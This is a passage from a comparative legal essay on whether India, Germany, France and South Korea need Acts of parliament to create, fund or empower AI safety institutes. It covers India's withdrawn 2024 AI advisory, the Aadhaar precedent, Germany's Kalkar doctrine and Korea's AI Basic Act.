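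These explanations help make sense of the outcome, but it could have been different. Until 2012, Australian governments of both main parties had spent money on the assumption that they needed no specific Act, and the Commonwealth's lawyers told the High Court that everyone had regarded this as the orthodox position. That changed because a father objected to a school chaplain and the judges were willing to reconsider the question. Canadian taxpayers and provinces have brought similar challenges, but Canadian judges have treated spending as different from regulation.

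The Australian rule gives that country's institute a reason to hire AI safety scientists or buy specified work from them, even where a grant would produce better research. Much of the expertise in testing models is in universities and small non-profit groups, which the Canadian institute can fund with few legal worries. But the Australian rule also means that grants need a legal basis that MPs can find and a court can check. The section 32B list weakens that advantage because ministers can add a programme without a debate, though they must still publish the addition, and senators can strike it out.

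## India's 2024 AI advisory and the earlier case of its identity authority

Australia and Canada set up their institutes without an Act but, unlike India, did not try to control the release of AI models without one. On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a letter telling them to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later. The Indian Constitution places few restrictions on ministers' power to create bodies and spend money that Parliament has approved. Earlier governments had used that freedom to give identity numbers to nearly a billion people before Parliament passed an Act on the subject. Ministers have much less freedom to restrict what people may publish or sell.

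### The permission requirement

MeitY addressed its advisory to platforms and "intermediaries", which in Indian law means companies that store or pass on other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. According to LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*, these companies needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model on the Indian internet. They also had to label the model's output as possibly unreliable, and MeitY suggested a pop-up asking users to accept this. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

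The law firm JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) explains that the ministry was building on a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes and reacting to a row over Google's chatbot Gemini. When a journalist asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini had replied that some experts described his policies that way. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to closer scrutiny of foreign technology companies before that spring's national elections. Given this background, officials would have struggled to defend the requirement as purely a safety measure.

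MeitY cited as its legal authority the due-diligence duties in its 2021 rules for intermediaries, made under the Information Technology Act 2000. Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for their users' content if they take due care. The rules set out what that care involves, including reasonable efforts to keep unlawful material off a service. Neither the Act nor the rules mentioned permission to release a model, so MeitY was stretching the duty of care to require companies to seek permission first.

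### Objections and withdrawal

Start-up founders protested at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the legal news site IPRMENTLAW. The wording also caused practical problems. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could cover all of them, and developers routinely keep testing models after release. MeitY had published no criteria for granting permission, no deadline for its decisions and no appeal process.

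Three days after the advisory, the deputy minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that the requirement was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. The advisory contained no such exemption. He also described permission as a kind of insurance for companies against consumer lawsuits, although no Indian law made a permit a defence to such a claim.

MeitY issued a replacement on 15 March. It kept the labels but dropped the permission requirement and the status report, according to the compliance firm Lexplosion. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry concerns were the reason. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reports that the ministry sent the new version to eight large social media companies.

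Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the episode as evidence of an agile government. MeitY corrected its mistake far faster than a legislature could have amended an Act. But Parliament would probably have asked what "unreliable" meant before passing the requirement, and a few days of consultation might have raised the same question.

### Whether the advisory bound anyone

IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. Section 79 requires intermediaries to follow any further guidelines the government "may prescribe", but the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. MeitY had not made the permission requirement a rule, which would have required the government to publish it and lay it before Parliament.

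The advisory could still have had an indirect effect. If a user had sued a platform over a harmful chatbot answer, a judge might have taken the advisory as evidence of what a careful platform would do, and a platform that had ignored it could have lost its protection under section 79. This threat was weaker for companies that build chatbots. Section 79 protects intermediaries, which pass on other people's content, and a company whose model writes its own answers may not qualify.

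MeitY is not known to have granted permission, refused it or punished anyone for not asking. Even so, a start-up with a new chatbot would have had good reason to delay its release during those two weeks. The government can order online content blocked under section 69A of the Act on grounds such as national security and public order, and the company might have wanted public contracts. The White House put similar informal pressure on OpenAI in 2026 when it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6.

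### What Indian ministers may do without an Act

Article 73 of the Constitution extends the central government's executive power to every matter on which Parliament may make laws. Ministers do not have to wait for Parliament to legislate. The leading case is the Supreme Court of India's *Rai Sahib Ram Jawaya Kapur and Others vs The State Of Punjab* (1955), which concerned the equivalent article for the states.

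Punjab had long let schools choose textbooks from a list of approved titles by private publishers. In the early 1950s the state took over the business. It published some books itself and accepted others only if the author gave it the copyright in return for a 5% royalty. The partners in a publishing firm argued that the state could not enter their trade without an Act. The court held that it could, because the publishers had lost customers but never had a right to be chosen by schools. The state would have needed specific legislation if running the business had required it to encroach on private rights.

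The judges also accepted that an Appropriation Act gives ministers enough authority to spend, a theory Australia's High Court rejected in *Pape*. Article 282 of the Indian Constitution also allows the central government to make grants for any public purpose, even one on which Parliament cannot legislate. In *Bhim Singh* (2010) the Supreme Court relied on that article to uphold a scheme that gives each MP money for local projects, although the only Acts supporting it were the annual appropriations. An Indian minister can therefore pay a university to test AI models without first having to find a suitable constitutional power, as an Australian minister must.

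Two later cases show the limits of this freedom. Police in Uttar Pradesh released Kharak Singh, an armed robbery suspect, for lack of evidence but kept watching him under the state's police regulations. They knocked on his door at night and sometimes woke him. In 1962 the Supreme Court found that these regulations were only instructions from the government to its own officers. Since they were not law, they could not justify interfering with personal liberty, and the court stopped the night visits. Most of the judges allowed the rest of the surveillance because they thought it infringed no fundamental right, a view the court abandoned in 2017.

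*Bijoe Emmanuel* (1986) is closer to the AI advisory. Three Jehovah's Witness children in Kerala stood for the national anthem at school but would not sing it. The school expelled them, relying on circulars from the state's education department. The Supreme Court ordered the school to readmit them. The Constitution lets the state limit free speech for certain reasons, but only by law, and a departmental circular was not law.

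An Indian developer could have used the same argument against MeitY. Requiring a permit for chatbots restricts both speech and the right to carry on a business, and Article 19 permits only reasonable restrictions on these rights, made by law. Foreign companies would have found this argument harder to use, because only citizens can claim the rights in Article 19. Google could still have relied on the guarantee of equal treatment, which protects everyone, or an Indian user could have sued over the loss of access to Gemini.

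### Nearly a billion identity numbers before an Act

India's best precedent for setting up a body before passing a law to govern it is the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). The Planning Commission (2009), which drew up the country's five-year plans, created it by a notification of 28 January 2009 as an attached office with a core team of 115. It was to give every resident a unique number, later called Aadhaar, so that welfare would reach the right people and nobody could claim twice. The authority linked each number to a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both eyes.

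The authority issued the first numbers in September 2010. That December, the government introduced a bill to give the authority a statutory basis, but enrolment continued while Parliament considered it. One MP asked the Ministry of Planning how, without a statute, the government would enforce the number if it became mandatory. Ministers maintained that enrolment was voluntary.

In December 2011 the Standing Committee on Finance (2011), a committee of MPs from both houses, rejected the bill in its existing form. The government had made the Article 73 argument to the committee, that its executive power was as wide as Parliament's power to legislate. The committee answered that going ahead while a bill on the same subject was pending was unethical and violated Parliament's prerogatives. It also objected that India had no general data protection law, that fingerprints might fail for many manual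 workers, and that nobody had properly estimated the full cost.

The committee had no power to stop the programme, and Parliament kept funding it. By March 2016 the authority had spent more than ₹70 billion. Meanwhile, welfare offices began asking people for the number, which made it harder to believe that enrolment was voluntary. In September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for not having a number, even where an official circular had made it mandatory. Two years later the court limited the number's use to a few named welfare schemes while it considered the wider challenge.

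The next government passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. It presented the bill as a money bill, which the upper house can delay for 14 days but cannot amend or block. The upper house, where the government had no majority, recommended five changes, and the lower house rejected all of them the same day. The authority announced its billionth number on 4 April, ten days after the President signed the Act, so nearly a billion people, in a country of about 1.3 billion, had enrolled before the law existed. The Government of India (2016) re-established the authority as a statutory body on 12 July.

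### How the Supreme Court treated the earlier data

Section 59 of the Act declared everything the government had done under the 2009 notification valid, as if done under the Act. This clause became more important in 2017, when nine Supreme Court judges ruled that privacy is a fundamental right. Any interference with privacy now needed a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means, and the authority had collected fingerprints for more than five years without such a law.

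In September 2018 the court upheld most of the Act by four votes to one. The majority accepted section 59, so the authority could keep the data it had collected before 2016 and did not have to ask people to enrol again. But the judges said that children whose parents had enrolled them must be able to leave the scheme as adults.

Justice Chandrachud dissented. He thought Parliament could not retroactively validate the earlier collection, because people had given up their biometric data without informed consent or the safeguards the Act later introduced. The 2009 notification had not mentioned biometric data. He would have frozen the database for a year and then had it destroyed unless Parliament passed a new law. His objection is persuasive, because even if a later Act can supply the missing authority, people were still not warned of the risk when they gave their data. By 2018, however, pensions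 and food rations depended on the database, and destroying it would have hurt many of the people the missing safeguards should have protected.

The majority was stricter with instructions that no Act supported. In 2017 the telecommunications department had sent phone companies a circular telling them to verify every subscriber with an Aadhaar number. All five judges rejected the requirement, and the majority quashed the circular because no law authorized it. If MeitY's AI advisory had been challenged in court, the ministry's lawyers would have had to explain how it differed from the circular.

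The ruling would give the government some legal support if it began collecting compute reports by advisory. Suppose ten developers answered such a request in 2027 and Parliament passed a reporting law in 2030. Under the majority's reasoning, the new Act could validate the earlier collection and let officials keep the reports. It could not criminally punish developers for refusing in 2027, because Article 20 forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences at the time.

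### New services under Article 115

Article 115 of India's constitution applies when the government needs money during the year for "some new service" that the annual budget did not contemplate. Ministers must then ask Parliament to vote the supplementary money, whereas the UK Treasury's new services rule normally requires a specific Act.

The Finance Ministry treats a new activity or policy as a "new service", and a large expansion of an existing one as a "new instrument of service". If the sum is large enough, a ministry must ask Parliament even when savings elsewhere in its budget would pay for the activity. It often does this by requesting a token ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) so that MPs can approve the purpose. The token vote is a routine way to inform India's Parliament of a new service, whereas Canadian Speakers strike out one-dollar items when ministers use them in place of legislation.

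The Department of Expenditure's *Amendment to Annexure-I of Appendix-3 of General Financial Rules 2017* (2024) revised the financial limits from April 2024. Ministries reportedly must tell Parliament about new spending above ₹50 crore and get its approval in advance for new spending above ₹100 crore. These figures are unconfirmed for late 2026. India's auditor general checks compliance and regularly reports ministries that have exceeded the limits without asking Parliament.

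### The AI Safety Institute and its budget

India announced its AI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Cabinet approved in March 2024, would incubate it. No Act created the institute or the mission. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would work on a hub-and-spoke model, with universities, research bodies and companies carrying out projects.

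An opposition MP, Derek O'Brien, had asked the previous month whether the institute would be an adviser and not a regulator. MeitY's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), spends several pages on computing, skills and data laboratories but does not answer his question. It states that a division of the Digital India Corporation runs the Mission. The corporation is a non-profit company under MeitY, formed under ordinary company law, so it can sign contracts in its own name, unlike the UK's AISI. But like any other company, it cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

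The Mission has budgeted little for AI safety. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) gives the Mission's total budget as ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. The part called Safe and Trusted AI, which includes the institute, gets ₹20.46 crore, which is about 0.2% of the total and less than AISI spends in two weeks. The Mission has set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies.

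If the reported limits still apply, the five-year safety budget is less than half the sum at which a ministry must tell Parliament about a new service, so MeitY could have started the institute from savings without a separate vote. The Mission as a whole costs far more than the limit and needed parliamentary approval through the budget.

Lack of legal authority has not been the main obstacle. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) reports that the government released ₹21.79 crore to the Mission in 2024-25 and ₹379.15 crore in 2025-26, together less than 4% of the approved total. In the March 2026 committee report, more than a year after the announcement, MeitY still described the institute as "being established". By then it had chosen eight research projects, on topics such as removing bias and making models forget particular data, and had invited proposals for tools to stress-test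 models and detect deepfakes.

### The bodies created in 2026

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) proposed three bodies: an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group, and the Safety Institute to do technical testing and research. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reported that MeitY had set up the group and the committee.

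The coordinating body, renamed the AI Governance and Economic Group, began work in April 2026 under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Its tasks include studying whether laws need to be amended and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" (Business Standard, *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*). The expert committee is purely advisory (Business Standard, *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory on India's AI governance*, 2026). The committee's members include two professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology and representatives of industry bodies (Business Standard, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*).

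Ministers clearly had power under Article 73 to create both. The group may also issue guidelines to make companies accountable for obeying Indian law. Guidelines that explain existing duties raise no difficulty, but if the group told companies not to release a use of AI it had marked "defer", it would repeat MeitY's mistake of March 2024.

The government has more leverage where it is the buyer. In October 2026 Vaishnaw said that only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for government AI projects (Aryan, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*). The Mission also subsidises access to more than 38,000 AI chips. MeitY could make pre-release testing a condition of joining the list, or require developers to report their training runs on subsidised chips. Neither condition would need an Act, provided officials treated applicants fairly, because a company that disliked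 the terms could decline the contract or the subsidy. The largest foreign developers train their models elsewhere, so they would escape the reporting condition.

### Existing duties and the planned law

India can already compel some information about AI incidents. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) cites government sources who said in September 2026 that there was already a duty to report AI safety incidents to the authorities. They probably meant the duty to report to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, whose powers come from section 70B of the Information Technology Act. CERT-In's 2022 directions give companies six hours to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems. Ignoring its demands can lead to a year in prison.

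That duty would cover an AI agent that hacked a system more clearly than a model that gave dangerous chemistry advice. It would also be a poor basis for routine compute reports, because section 70B concerns cyber security. CERT-In could ask about a model's training while investigating a breach, but a standing requirement to report the size of every large training run would need a link to cyber security that many models might not have.

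MeitY has also set binding requirements by amending existing rules. In February 2026 it changed the intermediary rules to deal with AI-generated content, and platforms now have three hours to remove such material once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*. The amended rules also require labels, which MeitY could only recommend in 2024. A court could still strike down the amended rules if they went beyond the parent Act.

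For years the government held that existing law was enough for AI. Vaishnaw abandoned that position on 8 October 2026, when he promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*). Two weeks later he said the risks had "crossed a threshold" and called for a new law (ETV Bharat, *Govt To Issue Consultation Paper On AI Law In Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

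## Germany, France and South Korea, where constitutions reserve matters to statute

An Indian developer's best argument against the 2024 advisory was that the state may restrict speech or trade only by law. Lawyers call this kind of rule a legislative reservation, meaning that the government may deal with certain matters only by or under an Act. Germany, France and South Korea have such rules in their constitutions, and their courts have developed them further. All three countries still opened AI evaluation institutes without first passing an Act, since none of the institutes could order a company to do anything. Developers in France and Germany are already subject to the EU's compute threshold and the Commission's information powers, so EU law imposes some of the duties that a national institute cannot.

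### The Kalkar decision

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, allows the state to restrict many basic rights only by or under a statute. In the 1970s the Federal Constitutional Court went further and held that Parliament must decide essential matters itself. The best-known case on this doctrine concerned a nuclear reactor.

Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act required a licence to build a nuclear installation. Officials could grant one only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972 they issued the first partial permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel, mainly plutonium, than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, lost in the local court, and appealed to a higher court in Münster. According to *Constitutionality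 of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a summary of the appeal court's 1977 decision, the court considered the section incompatible with the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy to the extent that it allowed fast breeders. It thought that Parliament had to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The judges agreed that the legislature must make the crucial decisions in fundamental areas, especially where the state regulates basic rights. Whether a decision is crucial depends on its subject and on how intensively it affects people. Permitting nuclear power was clearly a crucial decision, but Parliament had already made it by passing the Act, which covered fast breeders and set the main conditions for a licence. Kalkar was also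 just a prototype, and any decision to use breeders on an industrial scale was at least a decade away. If new dangers became probable, the legislature would have to act again.

The judges also said that Parliament has no monopoly on important decisions. The constitution gives the government tasks of its own, and ministers do not lack democratic legitimacy merely because voters don't elect them directly. This helps a minister who wants to set up an advisory institute without a parliamentary vote.

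The court also had to decide whether "existing scientific knowledge" was too vague. It compared three ways for a law to keep up with technology:

- A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Officials then need only find out what most practitioners accept, but practice lags behind new developments.
- It can refer to the state of the art, which is more current but makes the facts harder for officials and courts to establish.
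- It can refer to existing scientific knowledge, as section 7 did, which puts the most pressure on regulation to keep pace with research.

The judges thought a fixed safety standard, though easier to apply, would hold back both technical progress and public protection. They called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The wording created some legal uncertainty and gave officials more power, which the court accepted because officials could reassess changing risks better than Parliament could.

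### A German threshold set by regulation

Suppose the Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber, passed an Act requiring developers to report training runs above a threshold set by the digital minister. Article 80 of the Basic Law allows such delegation if the Act specifies the content, purpose and scope of the minister's power. The Bundestag would have to decide who must report, what they must disclose, how officials may use the information and what penalties apply. It could probably leave the threshold to the minister, because one fixed in the Act would become outdated, as a fixed standard for reactors would.

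A compute threshold would leave companies with less uncertainty than the wording in the Kalkar case, because a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take, while an engineer must judge which precautions current science demands. The Act would need more detail if crossing the threshold meant applying for a licence or stopping work, since those consequences are more burdensome than sending a report. An Act that only told the minister to "regulate advanced AI where necessary" would almost certainly fail.

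The doctrine's weak point is that it is hard to predict which matters the Constitutional Court will consider essential, a problem German lawyers have long joked about.

It can be unclear whether a government needs a statute to publish test results. In 1985 the federal health ministry published a list of wines found to contain diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and named the bottlers. Some bottlers complained that no statute allowed this. In 2002 the Constitutional Court rejected their complaints, holding that the government may give the public accurate and objective information as part of its ordinary task of leading the country. On the same basis, a German minister could probably publish a list of AI models that failed safety tests. But the court said that information can amount to a restriction if it has the aim and effect of one. A list designed to drive a developer out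 of the market would therefore need a statute.

### Article 87(3) and the German institute

German ministers can reorganise their own staff, but Article 87(3) of the Basic Law requires a federal Act to create an autonomous higher federal authority, meaning an agency separate from a ministry with its own nationwide responsibilities. New federal corporations and institutions under public law also require an Act. In each case, the federal parliament must have the power to legislate on the subject. The Bundesrat, the second chamber, which represents the states, does not have to consent to a higher authority. New regional or local federal offices require an urgent need and the consent of both the Bundesrat and a majority of all members of the Bundestag.

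The German institute has so far not fallen under this article. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a decision on 8 June 2026 by the National Security Council, a cabinet committee led by the Chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The government announced the institute on 31 August as a "virtual" body in Berlin that uses staff and skills from two existing agencies. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles protection against attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) handles unintended errors, such as a medical AI system missing a tumour. Both agencies already had their own statutes, so the institute added no new authority that would have needed one.

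To enforce the EU's AI Act, by contrast, Germany passed a statute. Three days after the council's decision, the Bundestag was due to debate a government bill to implement the Act (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The resulting law made the Bundesnetzagentur the central German enforcer. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) also describes the agency's advice desk and a "sandbox" in which small companies can test AI systems under supervision.

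Funding the institute raises fewer legal questions than making it a permanent body. German administrative courts have accepted since the 1950s that an item in the annual budget Act with a stated purpose is enough authority for most grants, except in sensitive cases such as subsidies to newspapers. A German minister funding a university's tests of AI models would therefore be closer to the Canadian position than to the Australian one.

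The table sets out the choices for the institute's long-term form.

| Form | Does it need an Act? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint team of existing agencies | No | Developers share information with bodies that also regulate |
| Division of a ministry | No | Ordinary public pay and close ministerial control |
| Autonomous higher federal authority | Yes, under Article 87(3) | A mandate that ministers cannot abolish by themselves |
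| Company owned by the federal government | Probably not to found it | Needs legislation for special rules on pay and budgets |

Pralle and colleagues favour the company. Their model is SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds high-risk innovation. The government founded it in 2019, four years before Parliament passed an Act to loosen the rules on it. The Act lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay staff more than comparable federal employees where there are compelling reasons, and carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. A company for AI testing could legally exist without similar legislation, but it might struggle to hire the people it needs. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, also proposed a quick founding by cabinet decision and, according to Pralle and colleagues, wants pay rules comparable to SPRIND's.

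The present arrangement also has a practical flaw. If a developer showed the institute an unreleased model in confidence, the Bundesnetzagentur could use what it learned to ask the European Commission to take enforcement action. Pralle and colleagues suggest sharing only general findings with the two agencies, not information about particular developers, but that is difficult while those agencies supply the institute's core. Access to models is already a concern. dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reported in June that the German government did not at first receive Anthropic's Mythos model.

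In late October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The opposition Greens want the institute to become an independent testing body, along with binding safety requirements for autonomous systems. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) records that members sent the Greens' motion to committee on 13 November. Ministers could do much of the strengthening of the testing body on their own, but the binding requirements would need German or EU legislation.

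### Statute and regulation in France

By contrast, Article 34 of France's 1958 Constitution lists the subjects that belong to statute, including civil liberties, serious crimes and their penalties, and taxes. Article 37 leaves every other subject to government regulation, so the prime minister can make binding general rules on those subjects without an enabling statute. If Parliament legislates on one of them anyway, the government can change the text by decree once the Constitutional Council confirms that the subject is regulatory.

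Article 34 also reserves the creation of new "categories" of public establishment to Parliament. A public establishment is a state body with its own legal personality, such as a university or a national museum. In a 1979 ruling on the national employment agency, the Constitutional Council held that two establishments belong to the same category if they have the same kind of administrative supervision and a similar field of activity. The government can create another establishment in an existing category by decree.

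| French body | How the state creates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service inside the central administration | Decree | ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, in 2009 |
| Public establishment in an existing category | Decree | A further national research institute |
| Public establishment in a new category | Act | A body with no close equivalent |
| Independent administrative authority | Act | CNIL, the data protection authority, in 1978 |

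The French government announced its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit in Paris. INESIA links four existing bodies: ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly. Ministers said they were not creating a new legal structure, so the question of which category it belonged to did not arise.

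The French government could probably also have created a separate institute by decree, either as a testing service inside the central administration, similar to ANSSI, or as a research establishment, similar to Inria. Choosing a network mainly spared the government administrative work and an argument over which ministry would own the institute. As a network, INESIA cannot legally employ scientists or sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer. One of its members or the state has to do so, and a developer must check which of the four members will hold its data.

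French ministers would find it harder to compel developers. In 1951 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, considered a rule in Montauban that required street photographers to get the mayor's permission before working. The court held that the mayor could limit photography where it disrupted traffic but could not require a permit for a lawful trade, because only Parliament could restrict the freedom to practise one. A decree requiring permission to train a large model would face the same objection.

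In France, the Prime Minister could try to suspend a dangerous AI service by decree, using a power that the Conseil d'État recognised in a 1919 case about driving licences. France had introduced the licences by decree in 1899, and a driver named Labonne, who had lost his, argued that only Parliament could require one. The Conseil d'État ruled against him, holding that the head of state could take nationwide measures to protect public safety without an Act. It later confirmed that this power had survived the 1958 Constitution and now belonged to the Prime Minister. A judge would ask whether an AI decree was necessary and proportionate, which would be easier to show for suspending a model that was attacking hospitals than for creating a permanent register of training runs.

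Penalties would also be weak, because French decrees can create only minor offences. The maximum fine for a first offence is €1,500 for an individual and €7,500 for a company. A heavier criminal penalty would need an Act.

### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone furthest in moving from an informal start to a statute. Its AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body that already had a legal basis in an Act on government research institutes. The science ministry could use ETRI's legal personality, staff and budget. Article 96 of the Constitution requires an Act to establish a ministry, but not to establish a centre within a research body.

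The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, on 26 December 2024, during the political crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, whose listed tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. This gave the institute a statutory mandate and a clear basis for public funding, but because the wording is permissive, a later minister could close it without breaking the Act.

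The Act sets out the main duties and leaves many details to a presidential decree, which the government can change without a vote in the Assembly.

| Subject | In the Act | Left to the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with very large compute | Developers must assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the minister | The compute threshold |
| "High-impact" AI | Duties for uses in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loans | Further fields and detailed measures |
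| Generative AI | Duty to tell users and label output | Methods and exceptions |
| Foreign companies | Duty to appoint a representative in South Korea | The size of company covered |
| Enforcement | Power to demand material, inspect and order corrections, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | The scale of fines for particular breaches |

The decree reportedly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and added conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is. Whether the government had changed the figure by late 2026 is unconfirmed. The extra conditions avoid burdening developers of large but harmless models, but they make it harder for a company to know whether it is covered. A model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold is exempt from this duty. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt, going by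 Jared Kaplan's December 2026 account of Anthropic's training compute.

A developer that crosses the threshold must manage risks as well as report, so the Korean scheme is broader than Biden's, but its sanctions are much milder. If a developer neglects the duty, the minister first orders it to correct the breach, and it faces a fine only if it disobeys.

### Limits on Korean delegation

Article 37 of the Korean Constitution permits restrictions on rights only by Act and only where necessary for national security, public order or public welfare. Article 75 lets the President issue decrees on matters that an Act has delegated "with the scope specifically defined". The Constitutional Court tests this by asking whether people could predict the outline of the decree from reading the Act.

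The court also requires the Assembly to decide essential matters itself, much as its German counterpart does. In 1999 it considered the licence fee that households with a television paid to KBS, the public broadcaster. The Act made the fee compulsory but let KBS's board set the amount with a minister's approval. The court held that the amount was an essential matter affecting people's property, so the Assembly had to decide it or take part in the decision.

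A developer could use that case against the compute threshold. The AI Basic Act names cumulative training compute as the measure but gives no minimum figure. Its wording does not expressly prevent a decree from setting the threshold at 10^20, which would cover many small companies. Developers cannot tell whether the duty applies to them until they read the decree.

The government can reasonably reply that the television fee was itself the burden on households, whereas the threshold decides who carries a burden that the Act describes. Compute figures also change faster than the Assembly can legislate, and the companies affected are specialists who can follow a technical rule. A court would probably uphold a figure of 10^26 for these reasons. The Assembly could have made the delegation safer by stating that the threshold must cover only the most capable models, or by setting a minimum figure.

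### Clarity against delay

The Korean Act specifies what developers must do, who may inspect them and how large a fine can be, and developers can challenge the decree if it goes beyond the Act. These are among the protections an informal scheme lacks, and India's developers had none of them when they received the 2024 advisory.

Members of the Assembly had been proposing general AI bills since 2020, and an earlier combined bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The Act then allowed about a year for preparation, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least another year after the Act took effect, so the first fines could not come before 2027. The institute had been working for nearly 14 months before any developer owed a duty under the Act.

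The need for legislation explains only part of such delays. Germany endorsed the international statement on AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but took more than two years to decide on its own institute, although the form it chose required no Act. France, which also needed no Act, announced INESIA within nine months of the summit. Germany took longer because of political priorities and arguments over money, location and responsibility.

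The delay matters most when officials discover a danger that existing law does not cover. Germany and South Korea can reduce this delay by using the method Germany's Constitutional Court approved in the Kalkar case, in which the legislature sets the duties and safeguards once and officials update the technical standard. South Korea has already done this for its compute threshold, which the government can lower by decree within months if it proves too high. But the Assembly will have to vote again to raise the maximum fine of 30 million won if it proves too small to influence a company that spends billions of dollars on training.
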